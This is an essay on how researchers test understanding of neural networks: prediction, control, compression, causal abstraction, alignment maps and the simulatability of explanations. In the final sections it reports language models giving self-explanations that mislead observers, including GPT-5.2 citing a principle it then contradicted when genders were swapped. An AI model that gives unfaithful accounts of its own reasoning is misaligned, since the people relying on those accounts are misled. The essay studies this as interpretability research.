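# Prediction, control and compression as tests of understanding a neural network

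## Why a fully visible network still needs a test of understanding

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, similar units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. The result is the unit's activation, which changes with the input while the weights stay fixed. Engineers choose how many units there are and how they connect, but the weights almost always come from training. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the network performs the task.

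Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network does what it does, and they have access that most other scientists lack. They can read every weight, record every activation, and intervene, which means setting or changing an internal value or component and observing the effect on the output. An intervention that removes or neutralises a component is called an ablation. Yet exact observations and perfectly repeatable experiments have not produced an understanding of these systems, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Gao and Ganguli (2015) made the same complaint about the networks of their day in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*.

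Part of the difficulty is that a network can be understood at more than one level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical or numerical implementation of that algorithm. A neural network's implementation is fully visible, since it consists of multiplications and additions that anyone can list. People want to know the algorithm, but there is no written description of it because nobody designed it.

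### The radio and the microprocessor

Biologists had this argument first. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined fellow biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with biology's methods. They buy a large supply of working radios, open them and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time. A lucky postdoc finds that removing one wire stops the music, because it is the only link to the antenna. A rival finds a different part that matters in other radios, and they argue over which part is important until somebody discovers the switch that determines which one the radio needs. They end up with a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal.

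A catalogue of a radio's parts and connections is enough to replace a burnt-out component. It is little help if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because mistuning doesn't change how the parts look or connect. An engineer could still fix the radio, and Lazebnik attributed this to the language engineers use. Their circuit diagrams are standardised and quantitative, and trained readers recognise familiar modules in them, such as an amplifier.

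The essay offers a test (can you fix it?) and a remedy (get a proper diagram), but only the test applies well to neural networks. In Brown's (2014) retelling, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, the engineer comes to understand the radio by tracing its components and drawing the diagram. A trained network comes with its diagram, including the exact strength of every connection, yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, knew no one who felt they grasped how such networks work. This is probably because a radio's diagram is full of modules that people designed and named, while training doesn't name the parts of a network.

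Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the thought experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, that was accurate to the individual transistor. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the processor's behaviours. In the ablation study, they forced each of the chip's 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for about 200, and stopped exactly one for 186.

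Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and a given game merely happens to depend on them at start-up. Their other analyses had similar problems. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though the pair knew that none of the examples they displayed had any direct connection with it. A method that reduces the activity of the whole chip to six signals did recover the processor's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but these real features explain almost nothing about how the chip computes.

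Jonas and Kording's ablations were crude, their measure was all-or-nothing, and their simulation only booted the games. They say themselves that the results would have meant more if they could have controlled which code the chip was running, or if they had set out to look for adders. So the study is good evidence against cataloguing the effects of interventions without a hypothesis, but much weaker evidence against interventions in general.

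The chip was also an easy case in one respect. Jonas and Kording could tell that their methods had failed because the right answer is in any textbook on computer architecture. There is no such reference for the algorithm of a trained network, and a researcher's sense of having understood it is a poor substitute. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". She proposes testing any claimed insight with a further experiment that could refute it. That requires an operational criterion, a test of understanding stated as something a person or program must be able to do.

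### Three tests on a network of ten weights

Researchers have proposed many such criteria, and most of them come down to one of these:

- Prediction: whoever understands a network can tell what it will do on new inputs.
- Control: whoever understands a network can change its behaviour in a chosen way by intervening inside it.
- Compression: whoever understands a network can give a short description that reproduces its computation.

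Lazebnik's repair is a test of control. Gao and Ganguli lean towards prediction. They take their benchmark from the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought understanding a theory meant being able to say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them.

A very small network can pass through all three tests on paper. It comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released as test cases for interpretability. ARC's researchers built this one by hand after analysing a trained network of the same shape. Its task is to report which of two numbers is the smaller. It is recurrent, meaning that it reads the numbers one at a time and carries its activations over from one step to the next. It has two ReLU units and ten weights:

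- input weights: +1 into the first unit, −1 into the second
- recurrent weights: (−1, +1) into the first unit, (+1, −1) into the second
- output weights: (+1, −1) for the first score, (−1, +1) for the second

Both activations start at zero. The two output scores, or logits, stand for "the first number is smaller" and "the second number is smaller", and the network answers with the one that scores higher.

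For the input (0.3, 1.1), the units receive 0.3 and −0.3 at the first step, and ReLU turns these into activations of 0.3 and 0. At the second step, the first unit receives −0.3 from the recurrent weights and 1.1 from the input, which add up to 0.8. The second unit receives 0.3 − 1.1 = −0.8, which ReLU cuts to 0. The output weights turn the activations (0.8, 0) into logits of (0.8, −0.8). The first logit is higher, which is correct because 0.3 is the smaller number.

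For any two input numbers x₀ and x₁, the units hold max(0, x₀) and max(0, −x₀) after the first step. A ReLU unit cannot hold a negative number, so the network spreads x₀ over two units. Their difference is x₀ whatever its sign, because max(0, a) − max(0, −a) = a for any a. The recurrent weights subtract that difference from the new input, so the first unit receives x₁ − x₀ and the second receives x₀ − x₁. ReLU splits x₁ − x₀ over the two units in the same way, and the output weights recombine it to give the logits x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁.

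That sentence about the logits compresses the network's ten weights and two steps of arithmetic into one subtraction and its negative. It also lets us predict that the network will be right on every pair of unequal numbers, including pairs nobody has tried, and that it will give no answer for equal numbers because both logits will be zero. It lets us control the network too. We can make it report the larger number by swapping the two rows of output weights, which exchanges the logits, or by flipping the signs of the two input weights, which changes two weights instead of four.

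The same network shows how Lazebnik's biologists go wrong. If we hold the first unit at zero throughout, the network never picks the first number. That result is correct, but labelling the unit "first number is smaller" would be at best half right. On the input (1, 0.5), where the right answer is the second number, the ablated network gives no answer either, because the unit also carries the 1 from the first step to the second.

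### Why each test needs a limit

As stated, all three tests are trivial to pass without understanding the network. Anyone can predict a network's output by running it, control its behaviour by retraining it on suitable data, and reproduce its computation perfectly by copying its weights. All of this is possible even for networks that nobody claims to understand.

Prediction, control and compression test understanding only when resources are limited. For prediction, the natural limit is on computation. Gao and Ganguli say that if the only way to predict a circuit's behaviour were to simulate it in full detail, they would be reluctant to say they understood it. In the small network, running the weights takes a dozen multiplications, while the shortcut takes one comparison. For control, the limit is on the size of the change, and for compression, on the length of the description. These limits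 matter little in a network with ten weights, because ten numbers are easy to copy, but they matter more as networks grow. People choose where to set the limits, so two people who agree on all the facts about a network can still disagree about whether anyone understands it.

Gurushankar and Grover (2021) give the most explicit version of such a test in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*. They start from Lazebnik's "fix it" and ask how to prevent cheating. In their definition, an agent who claims to have reverse-engineered a system may study it completely, but must then provide a program of at most M bits. Given a desired behaviour, the program must return the smallest set of interventions that produces it, or declare that no set of at most L interventions will do so. The size limit prevents the agent from storing a full simulation or a table of every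 possible intervention and its effect. Requiring the smallest set is meant to rule out replacing the whole system with one that already behaves as desired.

In one example, a message travels along the diagonal of a square grid of N × N nodes. To make the message come out at another node, one has to build a path there from the diagonal. A program given the message's route can find a shortest path by a simple rule, using memory that grows only with the logarithm of N, whereas a table of answers would need an entry for every node. The short description makes efficient control possible here, so the tests are not wholly independent, at least in a system this regular.

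Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no program can do this for every system in a sufficiently rich class, even with unlimited memory for the answer. The proof relies on nodes that can hold infinitely many different values, which gives the class the power of a general-purpose computer. A network on real hardware, however, stores its numbers to finite precision. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how hard the task is for any particular network.

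### What a pass would mean, and whose pass it is

Even with the limits in place, one can make two claims about a test. The modest claim is that passing it is evidence of understanding. The stronger claim is that understanding consists of passing it, so there is no further question about whether someone who passes understands the network.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses this for people who understand a subject, and much of it also applies to researchers who study a network. Queloz and Beckmann attribute the stronger view to the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that understanding just is practical mastery. On his view, a student of mathematics should practise the moves until they come reliably rather than wait for an inner light to go on. Queloz and Beckmann disagree. They hold that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its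 parts fit together, and that this way of organising the mind makes competence possible. A student can get a perfect score by rote and fail as soon as the questions change. They treat compression similarly, as a "shadow" that understanding casts. A stenographer who rewrites the astronomer Tycho Brahe's planetary tables in shorthand compresses them without learning anything about the planets, whereas Johannes Kepler's three laws compress the observations because they capture how planets move. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point with a zip file, which is no more enlightening than the original even though it is shorter.

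Someone on Brandom's side could reasonably reply that the exam example only shows the exam was too narrow. If the student could answer every question anyone might ask, it is hard to say what would still be missing. But nobody can set an exam that complete, and any test a researcher runs on a network covers only a sample of inputs or a few interventions. For such a test, the modest claim seems right on either view. The stronger claim starts to matter when a candidate does well on every test by a method no one can follow.

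A candidate explanation of a network might well be a program that no person can follow. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) rules this out by definition, because it describes mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms". Gurushankar and Grover allow the agent that understands the network to be human or artificial. ARC is looking for an algorithmic method for deducing facts about a network from its structure, and concedes that "interpretability" may not be the right word for it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal account of what a "mechanistic description" is, so there is no agreed definition to appeal to.

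The limits a description must meet also depend on whether a person or a program has to understand it. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unbounded computing power, which makes them a poor model of human beings. A description can be very short in bits and still take more steps to unpack than anyone could work through in a lifetime. For a program, it may be enough to limit the description's length and the computation it requires. A person also has to be able to hold the description in mind. Queloz and Beckmann expect systems trained only for predictive accuracy to drift towards what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex to read.

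## How a mechanism can be causally confirmed and still be opaque

Researchers can confirm how a network works without being able to read the mechanism, because the usual experimental check only compares outputs. They change something inside the network and compare the resulting answer with the one the proposed mechanism implies.

### Swapping values between two runs

The check relies on causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a simple model match corresponding interventions on the network. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual workflow. A researcher proposes an algorithm for the task, with one or more intermediate variables, and then looks for the part of the network that carries each variable. The researcher tests a pairing with an interchange intervention, which runs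 the network on one input (the base) but replaces the activations in the chosen part with those from a run on another input (the source). If the pairing is right, the network should give the same answer as the algorithm does after the same swap.

The share of swaps on which the two answers agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[N(b ← s) = A(b ← s)]

The sum runs over a set D of pairs, each with a base b and a source s. N(b ← s) is the network's answer after the swap, and A(b ← s) is the algorithm's. The bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. When people call a mechanism causally validated, they often mean that it has a high score of this kind.

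Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes logical AND. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden units without a ReLU:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. The candidate algorithm stores the first input in variable V₁ and the second in V₂, and returns V₁ AND V₂.

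Suppose a researcher pairs V₁ with h₁ and takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, the swap changes V₁ from false to true, so the answer becomes true. In the network, h₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network's answer is still false.

This is the only mismatch among the sixteen possible pairs of base and source, so the wrong pairing has an IIA of 94%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because AND is false most of the time and a network that answered "false" after every swap would get 75%.

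The pairing fails because neither hidden unit holds the first input by itself. The ten-weight network described earlier also stored a number as the difference between two units. Here the weights are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. Rotating it back recovers the inputs, with x₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and x₂ = 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁. If the researcher swaps the first of these combinations and then converts back to the original units, the hidden activations become (0.60, 1.28). The output is 0.08, so the network's answer is "true", like the algorithm's. With this change, the network and the algorithm agree on all sixteen pairs.

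In a large network, nobody could guess the right rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions, k, a variable may occupy. A program then looks for k perpendicular directions of length one, which form the rows of a matrix Q. Every swap has the form

h_new = h_base + QᵀQ(h_source − h_base)

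and so changes the activations only within the subspace that the k directions span. After each batch of swaps, the program measures how far the network's outputs are from the algorithm's answers and adjusts Q slightly to reduce the gap. The network's own weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as a set of subspaces, one for each variable, plus a remainder for activity that has no bearing on the behaviour.

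Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that takes four objects as input and outputs whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with this algorithm that had an IIA of 100%, whereas a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60%. Another algorithm, which just stores the identity of the first object for later, stayed around the chance level of 50%, so it is possible for an algorithm to fail the test.

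### Opaque to whom, and in what way

A mechanism that someone has located is still opaque to a person who cannot follow it in concepts they have, so it may be opaque to one person and clear to another. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. By this definition, opacity also comes in degrees, since someone may understand how a system produces some of its outcomes but not others.

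Concept bottleneck models are networks whose predictions must pass through a layer of variables with human names, such as "smoker" or "bronchitis". *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) defines two kinds of opacity. A model is causally opaque to a user who cannot understand the inner causal structure of its decision-making. It is semantically opaque to a user who cannot interpret the features its decisions rest on. For example, most adults could interpret a variable that records whether an addition carries a one, but most four-year-olds could not.

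A model can be easy to follow and still represent the world incorrectly. De Felice and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses both a digit and its colour to determine whether the digit is even. This process is easy to follow, but colour has nothing to do with whether a number is even.

Some validated mechanisms are hard to read only because of where the network stores a variable. "The first two objects are equal" is an ordinary idea, but the network that Geiger and colleagues studied stores it in a rotated subspace, so it isn't visible in individual activations. Once a program has found the rotation, the variable and its role are clear. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves that the coordinates inside such a subspace don't matter. If each variable has its own block of coordinates, any invertible re-coding within the blocks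 preserves the causal abstraction, as long as the researcher re-codes the correspondence with the variables too.

This guarantee doesn't extend to re-codings that mix the blocks. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are binary, we can replace x₁ with a coordinate that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Setting x₁ to 0 then means copying x₂ into the new coordinate, and working out x₁ requires both coordinates. The causal predictions stay the same, but no single block corresponds to x₁ any more.

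A causally confirmed mechanism is harder to understand when its variable matches no human concept. Researchers usually propose algorithms from what they already know about a task, so most validated variables have had a name from the start, but the formula for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't require one. A variable could be true for some inputs and false for others with no recognisable pattern. If the network's outputs after swaps matched the algorithm's predictions, that variable would be as well validated as "the first two objects are equal". This is semantic opacity, and it can persist even when the computation is easy to follow. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts an imminent failure from hidden states that don't help the people who must decide how to respond.

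The familiar name given to a variable can also be misleading. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it by a single word. DAS found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable recording whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97–98%. The subspace therefore stored the two words side by side rather than the relation between them. The same kind of search in the equality network gave chance results, which suggests that this network does store the relation.

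Finally, a causal structure can be known and still be too large to follow. Every variable may be named and every connection confirmed, yet nobody can keep enough of the structure in mind to see why it produces its output. Such a structure is causally opaque without being semantically opaque. Sun and Toneva (2026) warn in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that a search for the parts responsible for a language model's next-word predictions may return the entire model.

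Sun and Toneva suggest a way to make progress without reading such a mechanism. If a large network and a small one use the same algorithm, people can study the small one instead, provided it is readable. To test whether two networks do, they generate variants of each by altering components that don't matter for the task, then compare how similar the activations are within and between the two sets. One test case is indirect object identification, in which a model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The agreement score averaged 0.13 between two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. Earlier studies of the individual networks had grouped them the same way.

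### Any algorithm fits almost any network

A high IIA can be weak evidence for a mechanism, because a hypothesis can score well while specifying very little. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers and tested several algorithms at each of its twelve layers. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the complete sum had a perfect score at every layer, including early layers where the network had not yet added anything. If a swap carries over enough information about the source, the network produces the source's answer. Algorithms that first add two of the numbers specify more about the mechanism, but none of them was fully accurate in the middle layers.

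A more serious problem is that even detailed hypotheses can pass for the wrong reasons. DAS re-codes activations by a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function, which is called an alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any alignment map they like, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

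- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network's units can be divided up in an order that matches the order of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

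The theorem covers interventions that use values from runs on actual inputs, as interchange interventions do. Its assumptions exclude few networks that researchers would want to study. Sutter and colleagues show that, if numbers have unlimited precision, transformers (the architecture behind most language models) almost surely meet the second assumption before training. The third assumption can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice for language models.

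The alignment map can act roughly as a lookup table. Every input produces unique activations, so the map can identify which base and which source went into a swap. It can then convert the result into activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. In that case the map is carrying out the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than the final output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Such a map might let someone control the network's output without helping them predict it.

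Sutter and colleagues trained some of these maps to test whether they can be found in practice, since a proof that they exist doesn't settle that. Some were rotation-like linear maps, and others were flexible non-linear maps in the form of small invertible neural networks. On the equality task, the linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, in line with the earlier DAS results. With the non-linear maps, this difference disappeared and the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The apparent finding about where the network stores its variables had therefore depended on the choice of map.

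More worryingly, a non-linear map reached an IIA of over 80% on an equality network with random weights. For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters against an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. They got 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which cannot do the task even after full training. An untrained network has no mechanism for the task, so its score must come from the map.

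Training did not always find such a map. The score for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50% for every type of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small, because other experiments suggest that the activations contain the information. In another experiment on indirect object identification, they used one set of names for training and another for testing, and the test score was low.

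The perfect scores on untrained models came from sentences that were held out of training, so an ordinary split between training and test data doesn't detect a spurious map. Testing the map on names that were not in its training data might detect one, and takes fairly little extra work. Passing this test doesn't prove that a mechanism is real, but a map that works only for familiar names seems to have memorized answers rather than captured how the network works.

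### Many explanations that all pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a different problem that doesn't depend on powerful maps. They tested whether the standard checks single out one explanation, using networks small enough to try nearly every possibility. Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and it computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. An explanation of this network is an algorithm built from simpler logic gates, such as AND and OR, plus the places where the network computes each gate.

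In one of their two approaches, Méloux and colleagues started with circuits, which are subsets of the network's units and connections. They listed the possible circuits, ran each one as if it were a complete network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

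The other approach starts with an algorithm and uses interchange interventions to find it in the network. A search for only two algorithms found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

Many of these explanations contradict one another under Méloux and colleagues' definition, which counts both different algorithms and the same algorithm in different places. Counting differences in location probably makes the totals overstate the conflict, because a network could contain redundant copies of one mechanism. But two different algorithms passed the same test, so the conflict isn't only about location.

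Other networks also have multiple explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement that passed, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

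Encouragingly, networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models do many things at once, so they might have fewer explanations than these toy networks, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to find out.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations have to be unique. They argue that if the aim is to predict or control a network, an explanation that achieves this may be good enough even if others do too. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities and give identical predictions. Accepting several explanations seems reasonable for someone with a practical goal, but it is less satisfying for anyone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't identify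 a unique one in these experiments either.

### What it costs to restrict the maps

The usual reply to the theorem about alignment maps is to allow only simple maps, most often linear ones. The theorem doesn't apply to these maps, and some evidence suggests that they reflect real structure in the model. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model starts to learn indirect object identification at around training step 3,000. A flexible non-linear map scored near-perfectly throughout training, and even before the first step, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument.

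Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. A researcher who uses only linear maps could therefore miss a real mechanism and conclude that it isn't there. To choose the right restriction, one would need to know how the network encodes its variables, which is part of what the analysis was supposed to find out. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. The choice is especially difficult for opaque mechanisms, because a stranger encoding requires a more flexible map, and a high score is weaker evidence when the map is more flexible.

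Linear maps aren't entirely safe either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a thought experiment about a language model that chooses between "is" and "are". Suppose one activation, n, determines the verb, with negative values giving "is". Another activation, g, records the subject's gender but has no effect on the output. With made-up numbers, "the man" might give (g, n) = (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" (1, −0.5). The value of n is the same because both subjects are singular.

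Now suppose a researcher aligns a variable with the diagonal direction between g and n. The two subjects differ by 2 in g but have the same n. A swap along the diagonal spreads this difference over both activations, adding 1 to each. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, (−1, −0.5) becomes (0, 0.5), and the model switches to "are" because n is now positive. The swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb, even though g is not connected to anything.

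Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output, as a steering vector does. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

Parasite features also turn up in real models. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and a benchmark had suggested that it might store whether the ones digits carry a one. Rotations could not find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a two-dimensional subspace in which swaps changed the tens digit as the carry should. The model hardly needed this subspace to add, though. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues ablated it, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.1% on average.

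The ablation isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. However, the same type of map could also link the carry signal to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten, which would be strange if such maps identified the real carry.

We can easily dismiss the idea that a subject's gender decides whether a verb is plural because we know grammar. When a variable has no human meaning, we have no such knowledge to weigh against a high IIA, so the case for the variable depends entirely on further experiments, such as ablation and tests on unfamiliar inputs.

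## Prediction by an observer who has been given an explanation

An interchange intervention can confirm a mechanism without leaving anyone better able to predict the network. A more direct test of prediction gives an observer, who may be a person or another AI model, some inputs and counts how often they correctly predict the network's outputs. Simulatability is how well the observer does this with the help of an explanation. Researchers usually report it as a gain, which is the observer's accuracy A with the explanation minus the accuracy without it:

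simulatability gain = A_with − A_without

An observer who already predicts 95% of the outputs can't gain much. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

The result is 1 if the explanation makes the observer's predictions perfect, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it misleads the observer.

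Suppose a network labels 100 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right. Its 20 mistakes are all negative reviews that it calls positive, and 15 of them contain the word "masterpiece", as in "hardly a masterpiece". An observer who reads carefully but knows nothing about the network will label all 100 reviews correctly, and so match the network on 80. Somebody then tells the observer that the network calls every review containing "masterpiece" positive. Now the observer also predicts 15 of the mistakes and matches the network on 95 reviews. The gain is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, and the normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

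The observer's predictions have to be scored against the network's answers. If we scored them against the correct labels, this true and useful explanation would look harmful, because accuracy would fall from 100% to 85%. The network's mistakes are the informative cases. On the 80 reviews that the network gets right, an observer could predict its answer just by reading the review, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the observer understands the network.

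Whether explanations help people notice a model's errors is a different question from whether they help people predict its outputs. Someone who knows the subject well can judge every answer correctly without being able to predict what the model will say next. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates science and maths problems that were too hard for them to check, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. An explanation arguing for the answer raised the share of correct answers that people accepted from 61% to 75%. But people also accepted more of the wrong answers, so their overall accuracy rose only from 54% to 58%.

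### From stepping through a model to predicting it

The word "simulatability" was applied to models before it was applied to explanations. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton used it for models whose whole calculation a person could work through in a reasonable time. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) proposed experiments in which people predict a model's output using an explanation. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) ran such experiments, testing users before and after they saw explanations. They distinguished forward simulation, in which the observer predicts the model's output for an input, from counterfactual simulation, in which the observer is shown an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input.

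In counterfactual simulation, the observer predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question, because an explanation that begins "I chose B because..." already reveals the answer to the original. To predict the new answer, the observer has to infer something more general from the explanation.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formally defines counterfactual simulatability. The observer forms a mental model h, which assigns to each new input x′ either a predicted output or "cannot tell". An explanation scores well on generality if it lets the observer make predictions about inputs unlike the original, and on precision if those predictions match what the model does. A cautious explanation may score well on precision but poorly on generality, because it supports predictions about few inputs.

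*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which altering the input tested an explanation. Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, read a program containing a function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. One possible explanation was that the parameter names had misled it. If so, renaming them a and b should remove the error without changing what the program does. After the renaming, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 responses. An observer who only knew how to program would not have predicted either result.

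The choice of altered inputs matters a great deal, because an explanation may not help with inputs that differ too much from the original. Mayne and colleagues recount an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. This doesn't help an observer predict the model's answer when the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the observer doesn't know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Edits that are too small are also a problem, because they don't test how the model combines several considerations.

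### Explanations that language models give of themselves

Mayne and colleagues ran the largest of the 2026 studies. They asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes/no judgements and explain them. Most of the questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to quit, came from tables of data. For these questions, the altered inputs were real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Five models, including four of the 18, acted as observers on 7,000 pairs of original and altered inputs.

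Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. Perfect prediction was impossible because the models don't always give the same answer twice, but this randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. An observer who always predicted Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have had a normalised gain of 78%, while the actual gain was 36%.

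Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

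The results for people are much weaker. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. With the explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% (14 more correct predictions out of 700), and confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Two percentage points is a very small gain for a sample of this size, though Hong and Roth take it as evidence that explanations help people anticipate the model. The rise in confidence seems more important, and it should worry anyone who relies on their own sense of understanding.

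In the same study, explanations helped language models far more than they helped people. A weaker observer model gained about 30 points and a stronger one about 15, averaged over the three models being explained.

It is also unclear how much of these gains comes from information about the particular model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other families. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern using a language model as the observer and 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18 points on average. Most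 of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, which would have been useful whichever model wrote the reasoning.

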